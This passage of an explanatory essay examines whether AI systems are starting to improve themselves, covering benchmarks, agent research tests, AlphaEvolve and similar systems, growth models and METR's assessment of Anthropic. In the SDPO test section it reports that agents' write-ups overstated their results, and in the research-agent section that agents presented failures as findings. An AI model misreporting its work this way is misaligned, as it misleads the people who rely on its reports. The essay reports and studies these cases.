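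A more serious doubt is whether the tasks resemble real research. Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's two success rates for October gives a horizon of about two hours, less than a tenth of METR's highest figure. Naam (2026) makes a similar comparison at 80% success in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, and finds that estimates based on METR's measure were 33 times the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times the horizon inside Google.

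METR's tasks have clear goals and checkable answers, but a researcher's request may be vague and depend on things that only colleagues know. The same gap appears in ordinary office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two most capable public ones, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees. Long horizons are therefore good evidence of rapid progress but do little to show that a model could take over a researcher's job. Still, the horizon is also growing inside OpenAI, where success on its two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

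### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI tested whether models could find an innovation that worked as well as one that AI researchers had invented. It chose a human method published too recently for the models to have seen it (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*).

The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, or SDPO. In the usual training on practice tasks, a model attempts a problem and receives a score, which gives little information about where the attempt went wrong. SDPO shows the model feedback on its attempt, such as an error message, and calculates how that feedback changes the probability of each word in the answer. Training then adjusts the model's weights so that its probabilities without the feedback move closer to the changed ones, which helps it do better on later attempts.

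OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, although their experiments cost thousands of dollars. If SDPO had raised a score by 20 points, Sol would have raised it by three points and Fable by less than half a point. The agents' write-ups also overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about SDPO and still did not fully solve the problem.

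The test is hard because Epoch AI chose SDPO after it had worked, so the agents were compared with a success picked from many human attempts, most of which probably led to much less. A typical research team with the same budget might not have produced a method as good as SDPO either. But a chain of successors needs some successes of this kind, and these agents did not come close to one.

Some evidence from inside OpenAI points the other way. According to The Rundown AI, staff whom OpenAI interviewed credited people with a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped to generate key insights for the early training of GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. Interviews are weaker evidence than a controlled test, and "helped to generate" might mean anything from a remark to a discovery,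 but these interviews concern a newer model than those in Epoch AI's main test.

AI models can invent things in mathematics, as the proof about the Fourier transform showed, but there a proof checker can quickly confirm a correct result. Testing a new training method requires slow, expensive experiments with noisy results, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one.

### Judging results and starting again

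In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on whole research projects. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and asked an agent to answer each question and write a paper. An agent had six days, $3,000 of access to Claude Opus 4.8, and further credit for experiments. It could also use the open web, but could not look up the answer because the original papers were not yet public. The original researchers graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

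The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original researchers rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents began well, with ideas close to those of the human researchers. They then tested these ideas on small data sets they had picked by hand or made up, took the disappointing results as proof that the ideas were wrong, and presented these failures as findings. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and did not fundamentally change their approach after that, though each finished with time to spare and more than half of its model budget unspent.

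The agents could get fairly accurate reviews of their papers, but they could not use the criticism to produce better results. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and no review recommended acceptance. The reviewers noticed many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments.

Two projects are a small sample, and the graders had their own favoured answers and knew that an AI system had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and Codex and found nearly all the same faults, so the choice of model or agent program does not explain them. Anonymous peer review would remove the graders' bias, and some AI-written papers have passed it. But developers can submit many papers and publicise only the ones that succeed, and anonymous review is unreliable. When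 NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, one rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

METR's judgement tasks gave similar results. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a good test is part of building a successor, because developers need to find out whether the new model is better than the old one.

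### Choosing a direction

Most research decisions are small ones about what to try next, and Anthropic has compared Claude's decisions with those of its researchers. It picked 129 moments from real research sessions on open-ended problems when the researcher had gone astray. It showed models only the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the researcher's or the model's next step was better. Claude Opus 4.5's step was judged better 51% of the time in November 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview's 64% of the time in April 2026.

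The 64% comes only from moments Anthropic chose because the person had made a poor decision. In the same comparison on 127 moments at which the researcher's next step was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If both rates held in general, a model would beat the researcher more than half the time only if over two-thirds of the researcher's decisions were poor. The rise between the two models is better evidence than either percentage, because both models were tested on the same moments.

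Larger choices, such as what to study, are harder to test. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a coding agent that picked its own questions and produced five papers without research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers at or near the standard for a small workshop but below that for a main conference, and low on novelty. People still had a good deal of influence over the direction, because the kind of research changed with the one or two sentences they had written to set the research area.

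Anthropic has begun publishing an estimate of how much of its own research and development Claude "leads", meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI developers make this figure public. The share, weighted by how long each task would take a person, rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Some of the ratings come from Claude itself. A person has usually written the broad prompt, so the figure is better evidence that Claude can design an approach than that it can choose the goal.

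Favaro and Clark argue that skill at choosing research problems may matter less than it seems. Big ideas, such as the transformer, arrive years apart, and in between, most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Claude is good at that sort of work. They add that choosing problems well may be another ability that AI models lack for a while and then acquire, as they did with explaining jokes.

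Two ideas, the transformer and a better balance between model size and data, brought most of the gains in language models' training efficiency between 2017 and 2023. Researchers found the better balance by training many models of different sizes and comparing them. Today's agents could probably do much of that comparison, though someone would have to decide it was worth paying for.

### Chips, electricity and data

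A successor also needs hardware and electricity, and AI models supply very little of either. People build the chip factories, power stations and data centres, and decide how much to spend on them. Favaro and Clark think progress could stall for lack of chips or electricity even if the models were clever enough. But AI can help make better use of the existing supply, and it has made small improvements to the chips.

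AI does more of the work on data. Models can write practice problems, grade answers and produce examples for other models to learn from. OpenAI said in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the post-training of a model called Luna and had saved researchers several weeks. Post-training is the further training that follows the first long stage on text. Kirgis and colleagues note that the 81-page document OpenAI published about the models does not mention this contribution, so outsiders have little basis for judging how large it was. Luna is also smaller than Sol, whereas a chain of self-improvement needs models that help to make something more capable than themselves.

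### AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine

Two systems from 2025 went some way towards using an AI system's output to improve that system or its successors. One was AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced that May. People give it a program, mark the parts it may change, and write a second program that scores the results. Google's Gemini language models propose edits, the scoring program tests each new version, and AlphaEvolve builds further edits on the versions that do well.

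AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best previous general method, which dated from 1969. It also found a new rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide, and it removed some unnecessary parts from the circuit design of a future Google chip. It made one of the basic calculations in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut the total training time by 1%.

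The faster training is a real closed loop, because Gemini models sped up the training of later Gemini models. But the saving was only 1%, and it did not make the later models more intelligent. People also chose which calculation to improve and wrote the program that scored it.

The Darwin Gödel Machine improves itself more directly, because its agent edits its own program. The agent gave itself better tools for viewing and editing files, and it learned to produce several solutions and pick the best. Zhang and colleagues found that the improved agents also did better when they ran on other language models, so the gains were not limited to the original model.

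Kirgis and colleagues list two later systems that change other parts. Karpathy's Autoresearch (2026) has an agent repeatedly edit the training code of a small language model, keeping the edits that help. Many of the useful edits adjusted settings, such as the constants in the rule that updates the weights, and Karpathy did not claim they were ground-breaking research. Weco's AIDE² improves the tools and instructions of an agent that runs experiments.

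| System | What it can change | What people fix in advance |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | The marked parts of a chosen program | The problem, the scoring program and the language models |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The program around its own language model | The language model, the tests and the rule for choosing which agent to modify |
| Autoresearch | The training code of a small language model | The score to improve and the agent that makes the edits |
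| AIDE² | The tools and instructions of an agent that runs experiments | The tests that decide which changes to keep |

None of the four systems replaces the language model that proposes the changes. They could work well together, since one might improve the training code and another might improve the agent that edits it. All of them rely on a score that people have chosen, and today's agents are best at raising a fixed score.

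### What is the "self" in self-improvement?

Eryk Salvaggio, who writes about AI and culture, has asked what the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" refers to. Whether the process can be said to have begun depends partly on the answer. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the self is a program that edits its own code, which is close to what the phrase suggests. But most of the system's ability comes from a language model that remains unchanged.

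Claude writes training code at Anthropic, which the company uses to train a new set of weights. The model that wrote the code doesn't itself improve. This doesn't affect Good's argument, which only requires each machine to design a better one. It does matter to his worry about motives, since a model that helps build its successor may be helping to replace itself.

A third possible self is the whole company, with its staff, models and chips. Anthropic is using its models to make better models, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) judges that AI is probably speeding up the company's progress. But self-improvement in this sense is old, and Lanier never denied that people can use good tools to make better ones. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, and toolmakers used lathes to make better lathes long before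 that.

His objection was about software that could carry on without them. To meet that objection, a model would have to choose what its successor should be good at, find a way to achieve that, and tell whether it had succeeded. People could still supply the chips. Favaro and Clark, who have seen more of Anthropic's evidence than outsiders have, write of such a system, "We are not there yet".

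## Does AI-driven progress speed itself up, or run out?

AI systems cannot yet design their successors unaided, but they already help people do so, and that help can speed up progress without starting a runaway. Suppose a company gets an AI agent that triples the amount of research its staff can do, but the agent never improves. The company's models would improve faster for a while, but its researchers would use up the easier ideas sooner, so the pace would gradually fall back to what it had been. In a runaway, each better model would raise research effort by enough to make up for the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

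### A growth equation

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes this contest with an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for innovation in general. *A* is the level of the software, and doubling it halves the compute needed for the same result. *R* is research effort, and *c* is a constant.

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *R*<sup>*a*</sup> × *A*<sup>−*b*</sup>

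The exponent *a* measures how much extra effort helps. If *a* is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth. It is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent *b* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *b* is 1, the same effort brings half as much growth each time the software doubles.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips. When the software needs half the compute, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*<sup>*a* − *b*</sup>, so growth accelerates only if the ratio *a*/*b* exceeds 1. Each doubling takes 2<sup>*b* − *a*</sup> times as long as the one before. In the table, *b* is 1 and the first doubling takes a year.

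| Who does the research | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| AI, with *a*/*b* = 1.2 | 0.87 times | 5.8 years |
| AI, with *a*/*b* = 1 | The same | 10 years |
| AI, with *a*/*b* = 0.8 | 1.15 times | 20 years |
| A fixed number of people | 2 times | 1,023 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. The next doubling then takes three months if the ratio is 1.2, but four years if it is 0.8. At 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years, which is impossible, as is the result of Chalmers's four-year example. A small difference in the ratio therefore determines whether progress keeps speeding up or gradually slows down, and nobody can yet measure the ratio precisely enough to tell which will happen.

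### Ideas get harder to find

The best-known evidence for diminishing returns is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. In every field they examined, it took more and more research effort to keep up the same rate of progress. Moore's law held for decades only because research effort kept growing. By 2014, it took about 18 times as many researchers to double the number of transistors on a chip as it had in the early 1970s.

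This finding doesn't rule out a runaway. If growth is steady, *R*<sup>*a*</sup> must be rising exactly as fast as *A*<sup>*b*</sup>, so *a*/*b* is the number of times the technology doubles for each doubling of research effort. The 18-fold rise in effort is a little over four doublings, and the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times in the same period, which gives a ratio of about 5. Ideas about chips became much harder to find, yet each doubling of effort brought far more than one doubling of the number of transistors. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues' figures give a ratio of only about a third. Ideas about AI almost certainly get harder to find too, so the question is how quickly that happens.

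Cunningham and colleagues put the ratio for AI software at about 1. The compute needed for a given result had been falling to a third each year, while the number of staff at leading companies and the supply of chips had each been roughly tripling. Software efficiency and research effort had therefore been doubling about equally often. At this ratio, if an agent tripled a company's research effort once and never improved, the company would eventually get about a year ahead of where it would have been, and its lead would then stop growing.

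The ratio is very sensitive to the estimate of software progress. The ninefold annual gain in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* would make the ratio 2. Estimates that separate small models from large ones are lower. They put the gain at 1.5 times a year for small models, which would make the ratio about 0.4, and 2.5 times for the largest, which would make it about 0.8. The evidence fits both a strong runaway and a quick fade.

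### What a point on the index is worth

The equation also rests on the assumption that research effort rises in proportion to the software's efficiency. That is a guess, because a more efficient model may be no better at research, or much better. Cunningham and colleagues therefore divide the feedback into three steps and multiply their strengths. They expect a self-sustaining acceleration, one that needs no growth in human labour or compute, if

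return to research × gain in effort per index point × 6.5 > 1.

The return to research is the ratio *a*/*b*. The index is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one scale. The figure of 6.5 means that doubling the software's efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. With a return of 1, research effort must roughly double over those 4.5 points to keep up as new ideas get harder to find, so each point must raise effort by about 15%.

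Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. To keep progress from slowing through this feedback alone, switching to the newer model would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues doubted that the gains had been that large. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 alongside the company's first coding agent. If AI had made researchers four times as productive over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff estimated, the gain would be about 9% a point. At that rate, each doubling of efficiency would raise effort by only about 50%, and progress that relied on this feedback alone would slow down.

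The fourfold estimate is probably too high, which strengthens their conclusion. But they expect the gain per point to rise, because moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The conclusion also depends on their estimate of the return to research. If the return is 2, as the faster estimate of software progress implies, the threshold falls to about 8% a point, so 9% is enough.

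Whitfill, who co-wrote the paper, and Cunningham discuss it in a July 2026 note for METR (2026). They call the calculation very loose and a first draft. They avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because some people use it for any feedback from better models to better research, while others reserve it for feedback that makes growth faster than exponential, or for research that needs no people. Whitfill and Cunningham think the strength of the feedback matters most. They list several things that might make an acceleration fizzle out, including shortages of data and compute, but do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They cannot rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

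### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR then sent staff to measure the acceleration at Anthropic. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people examined the company's data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), though Anthropic gave them free use of its models for the work.

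The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different ways of analysing the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do. If the early scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration would be measurement error. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear goals, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

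METR's staff tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and the pace without it would be about 1.2. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the staff were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, though they thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. They also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

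Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to keep it from helping other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the redacted parts include the analysis of bottlenecks. The finding that no bottleneck stands in the way is therefore the hardest for outsiders to assess.

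METR's estimate is close to Anthropic's own. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the document, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold for automated research.

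The result surprised some close observers. Mowshowitz mentions that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In August 2025, experts had given a median probability of 20%, and experienced forecasters 8%, that growth in effective compute (training compute combined with software efficiency) would triple by 2029. A year later, one company seems to be a good part of the way to that tripling.

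### A faster pace can have other causes

The pace of AI progress had nearly doubled before, when AI did little of the research. Epoch AI's index shows a 90% acceleration in April 2024, roughly when developers began to train "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI also compared four measures separately and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, again apparently because of reasoning models. People invented that method, and an invention can raise the pace without any feedback. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so nearly all of it comes after that acceleration, and the new acceleration is on top of it.

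In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous commenter redrew METR's chart in several ways. The scores also fit a single large jump when Anthropic developed its Mythos models, followed by progress about 1.6 times as fast as before. One unusually large or well-designed model might cause such a jump. The commenter accepted that the pace might have doubled, but suspected that it had doubled only recently. Two of the eleven Anthropic researchers METR quoted mentioned hiring, and one thought it was the biggest factor.

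The speed of progress alone can't show whether improvement feeds on itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this point with a "reproduction number" for AI research. The number compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder, much as epidemiologists compare new infections with old ones. Better research methods can speed up progress without changing the number. The number can also pass the critical level before anyone sees progress accelerate, just as an epidemic can start growing while there are still few cases.

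### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers much more than twofold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Models improve through better software and more training compute. Suppose each had contributed half of the progress. If compute grows no faster than before, software must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, because ½ + 3 × ½ = 2. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

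Better software depends on researchers' work and on compute for experiments. Cotra gives them equal weight, so progress is proportional to the square root of each. Under that assumption, researchers must work four to nine times as fast to make software improve two or three times as fast with no extra compute. Since the acceleration began, the difficulty of finding new ideas has also been rising faster, which raises the estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times from the company's internal models.

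A tenfold speed-up lets each researcher do ten days' work in one, including the reading, thinking and talking. That helps more than having ten times the staff, because large teams duplicate work and have to coordinate. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says its author had thought even a fourfold speed-up of this kind very unlikely. Kwa (2026) concluded from Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code that coding agents had at least doubled researchers' output, though others at METR disagreed.

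Cotra's figure depends heavily on METR's. If the overall pace has risen by a factor of only 1.4, as METR estimated when it included every developer, software would have to improve 1.8 times as fast. Researchers would then need to work just over three times as fast, even without allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

Faster researchers produce better models, which speed the researchers up again. If this continues to compound, Cotra writes, the "naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". A simplified example gives a similar date. Suppose Anthropic made as much progress in the past twelve months as used to take two years, and each advance of that size doubles the pace. The next advance takes six months, and each later one takes half as long as the one before, as in Chalmers's rounds, so all of them fit into a year.

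The same evidence also fits a much slower acceleration. If each block added only as much speed as the first increase did, the pace would rise to three, four and then five times the old rate, and the next three blocks would take 8, 6 and just under 5 months. One observed doubling cannot show which pattern will hold, and Cotra's "if" is the assumption that the faster one will.

Her assumptions also imply that each further doubling requires researchers to speed up a lot. To go from twice the old pace to four times, software would have to improve seven times as fast as it used to (½ + 7 × ½ = 4). Since 7<sup>2</sup> is 49 and 3<sup>2</sup> is 9, researchers would have to become more than five times as fast as they are now, even if ideas got no harder. That may happen. Estimates by Anthropic's staff rose from about four times in March to about twelve in the autumn, but these are informal figures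 about different models.

Cotra's tenfold speed-up can also be compared with the threshold of Cunningham and colleagues. If researchers' work counts for half of research effort, a tenfold speed-up multiplies effort by the square root of ten, or about 3.2. Spread over the 16 index points up to Opus 4.8, that is about 7% a point, and less if Anthropic's newer, higher-scoring models are included. Even 7% is well short of 15%, though it is close to the 8% that would be enough if the return to research is 2. But effort could have risen much faster than this average over the last few points, and future progress depends on those.

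### Experiments need compute

The main objection to a runaway in software alone is that even clever researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute went into the final training of its models, and most of the rest went into experiments. AIs that do research also need chips to run, so they may compete for chips with the experiments they propose.

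How much this matters depends on whether thought can replace experiments. *L* is researchers' work and *E* is compute for experiments, and both start at 1. The table shows how research effort changes when *L* rises a hundredfold and *E* stays the same.

| How work and compute combine | Formula for effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Either can replace the other | (*L* + *E*)/2 | 50.5 times |
| Each partly replaces the other, as Cotra assumes | √(*L* × *E*) | 10 times |
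| Each mostly needs the other | 2/(1/*L* + 1/*E*) | 1.98 times |
| Fixed proportions | The smaller of *L* and *E* | No gain |

In the third case, even infinitely fast researchers could at most double research effort without more chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to try to find out which case is closest to the truth. Their baseline calculation suggested that researchers and compute can easily replace each other. When they accounted for experiments on leading models growing along with the models, research seemed to require both. The data don't show which calculation is right, and the two have opposite implications for a runaway.

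Better researchers can get more from each experiment. They can test an idea on a smaller model, stop a hopeless run early or write code that uses the chips better, as Claude has done in Anthropic's speed tests. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. The company evidently thought that work was worth taking chips from other uses. But the first efficiency gains are likely to be the easiest. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

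### The slowest job sets the pace

Training can limit the pace of AI research, as manufacturing limits the pace of chip design. If each model takes two months to train, a company that trains one at a time can produce at most six a year, however quickly machines do the rest of the work.

A similar limit applies inside the software. If running a model requires two calculations that at first use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them, making that one a thousand times more efficient saves just under half of the total compute. Progress would look dramatic until AI had made most of the savings it could, and then it would stall. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. The ratio in the growth equation would exceed 1 for a while and then fall.

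Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples. Agents have so far gathered the low-hanging fruit. A robot that can reach only the lower branches clears them quickly and then has little to do, while a taller robot finds more apples. A plateau for one generation of agents would therefore be little evidence of how far the next could go. Continued progress depends on whether the improvements each generation can find are enough to help build a more capable one.

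Hardware growth is also slow because chip factories, power stations and power lines to data centres take years to build. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Economist figures quoted by Cunningham and colleagues. The acceleration that METR measured happened while Anthropic's compute was growing, so it doesn't show what would happen if the chips ran out.

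A halt in hardware might also stop progress in software. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* traces most of the recent gains to methods that work best at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which a better algorithm is useless until a company has enough compute to benefit from it. Even a large number of AI researchers working on fixed chips would then discover only methods that need bigger computers than anyone has built. Cunningham and colleagues also offer a more hopeful explanation for the pattern. Developers may have found methods suited to large scale because they expected more compute every year, and they might have found other methods if they had expected compute to stay fixed.

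Companies can also use better AI to get past these limits. Better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data, which lead to better models. This economic feedback is slower than feedback through software because construction takes time, but it doesn't depend on getting ever more out of the same machines. An acceleration that relied on it would not be a runaway in the strict sense, since hardware would be growing too, though the difference might not matter much to people outside the company.

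### Chollet's objection and science as a whole

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued against runaway self-improvement in a November 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He wrote that intelligence is always specialised for some set of problems, and that a mind's surroundings limit what it can achieve. In his view, people owe most of their abilities to language, books and tools that others made, so a better brain on its own would gain less than believers in an intelligence explosion expect. He also argued that self-improving systems already exist, such as science, which uses its own discoveries to make more. He thought science had advanced at a roughly steady rate even though the number of scientists had grown exponentially.

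Yudkowsky replied within weeks. He accepted that no mind can be good at every conceivable problem, but pointed out that the real world is orderly, and that the human brain outperforms the chimpanzee's at a huge range of tasks for which neither evolved. A better general-purpose brain is possible because one has already evolved.

Chollet's example of science is more troublesome for believers, since it resembles the growth equation with a low ratio. But it leaves out the disputed step. Scientists' instruments and knowledge improved while their brains stayed much the same, and new scientists had to be raised and educated. An AI company can copy a better researcher as soon as it has trained one. The ratio measures whether this is enough to overcome the growing difficulty of research, and we can't determine that from the history of human science.

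Chollet was right that no mind improves in isolation. AI companies have needed more chips, data and staff every year, and most of the knowledge in trained models comes from people. His essay gives a good reason to expect bottlenecks, but not at any particular level.

### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued more broadly that inventing AI methods, developing useful products and getting people to adopt those products each have their own speed limit. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electricity, because their owners had to rearrange buildings and work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to transform the economy over decades for similar reasons. In dangerous or heavily regulated work, people have to gain experience with a new system before they can trust it, and more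 intelligence cannot replace all of that experience.

In a reply called *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the forecasting group AI Futures Project argued that people were already adopting AI much faster than this, including doctors who did not wait for their institutions to approve it. More basically, feedback in AI research doesn't require the rest of the economy to change. An AI company can start using its new model on the day it finishes training, and its staff are unusually willing to reorganise their work around it.

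Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by distinguishing narrow capabilities, which are useful for improving algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the economy. Only the narrow ones have to feed back into AI research for it to accelerate. Progress might then speed up most in programming, mathematics and other work that computers can check, while messier jobs change slowly. METR's results fit this picture because they concern tasks with clear goals. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about hospitals and factories even if they underestimated what would happen inside AI companies.

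Slow adoption would eventually reduce the revenue and investor confidence that AI companies need to pay for chips. This would matter less to a company whose software improved quickly enough on the chips it already had, but a company that needed several times as much compute every year could not accelerate for long without customers.

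## Does the hope of better machines justify accepting faulty ones?

AI companies pay for their next models partly by selling their current ones, which have faults. Lanier objected to the belief in runaway self-improvement mainly because he thought believers were too forgiving of such faults.

This pragmatic objection could be a causal claim that belief in future superhuman machines makes people build worse software and put up with it. It could also be a moral claim that a speculative gain does not excuse faults that harm people today, or it could be practical advice. Lanier wrote that his argument shows a "pragmatic advantage to holding an anti-AI belief", because people who believe in AI are more likely to tolerate bad software.

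Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others. For example, a company may be wrong to use future progress as an excuse for harming its customers, even if belief in runaway self-improvement has no effect on software quality.

### Useful disbelief

Disbelief in a runaway might lead to better software, but that wouldn't be evidence that a runaway won't happen. Lanier distinguished his practical point, which he called the "more sophisticated reading" of his argument, from an attack on the idea of machine sentience.

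Lanier's advice to disbelieve in a runaway helps only if believing in one leads people to accept faulty software. Even then, high standards are a simpler remedy, because a programmer can expect a runaway and still test every release. Disbelief could also do harm if it is mistaken, because people rarely prepare for something they have persuaded themselves to ignore.

However, a belief can help make itself true. Lanier called treating technology as autonomous "the ultimate self-fulfilling prophecy". Investors who expect powerful AI pay for the chips that make it more likely, so progress might slow if enough of them stopped believing in it. But a forecaster has to go by how many investors actually believe, regardless of how many should.

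### Word's guesses and needless loans

Lanier blamed belief in AI for the features in Microsoft Word and PowerPoint that guess what the user wanted to type. Almost everyone he asked hated them, and he had never met a Microsoft engineer who could turn them off completely on his computer.

Lanier also described how Americans change their behavior to suit the programs that calculate their credit ratings. People take out loans they don't need, because a record of repaid loans improves the rating. This can be sensible for the borrower, for example if a needless loan costs $50 in interest and the better rating saves $2,000 on a mortgage. But the lender learns little except that the borrower knows how ratings work. He thinks people who do this make themselves stupid so that the software will seem smart.

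Both examples show people adapting to a crude program, but neither shows that hope for future machines is the cause. A designer who lets Word guess may overrate what the program can already do. A lender may use a rating because it is cheap and predicts repayment well enough. Both could act this way even if they thought runaway self-improvement was impossible.

Lanier's own essay offers a rival explanation, that faster chips push companies to revise their programs in a hurry. Kurzweil attributed slow software to users' constant demand for new functions. He argued that if users did without them, faster chips would soon remove the delays. To separate the effect of belief from the effects of haste and demand, someone would have to compare believers with disbelievers who work to similar deadlines for similar customers.

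### The Turing test in reverse

In Turing's test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing proposed that if the judge can't, we should treat the machine as intelligent. Lanier objected that the judge might also fail because the person has become less intelligent. He thought machines were already passing small Turing tests every day, whenever people put up with stupid software. He even wrote that there is no "epistemological difference" between artificial intelligence and the acceptance of bad software, meaning that nobody could tell them apart.

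Kurzweil replied that no machine had passed the Turing test. Lanier had mentioned the Loebner Prize, an annual contest. Kurzweil, who had served on its prize committee, called it only a "narrow Turing test" because the conversations kept to set subjects. He was right about the contest, but this doesn't answer Lanier, who had called it a distraction from the everyday tests that worried him.

People can often test whether a machine has improved or its judges have become more gullible. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges hold five-minute typed conversations with a person and a program at the same time. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to adopt a persona, passed for the human 73% of the time. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, did so only 23% of the time. If the judges had just become gullible, ELIZA should have done well too.

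Some checks don't involve a human judge. A proof-checking program accepted OpenAI's result on the Fourier transform, and it applies the same standard to every proof, where a person might relax it. Lanier's warning applies best where the only test of a program is whether people tolerate it.

### When a future gain could excuse a present fault

The moral claim needs some limits, because people reasonably accept present harm for uncertain future gains all the time. Patients take drugs with unpleasant side effects, and volunteers take part in medical trials that may fail. Suppose that *G* is the value of some future gain, *d* is the amount by which leaving a fault in place raises the chance of that gain, and *C* is the harm the fault does, less the cost of fixing it. Leaving the fault brings more good than harm overall only if

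*d* × *G* > *C*.

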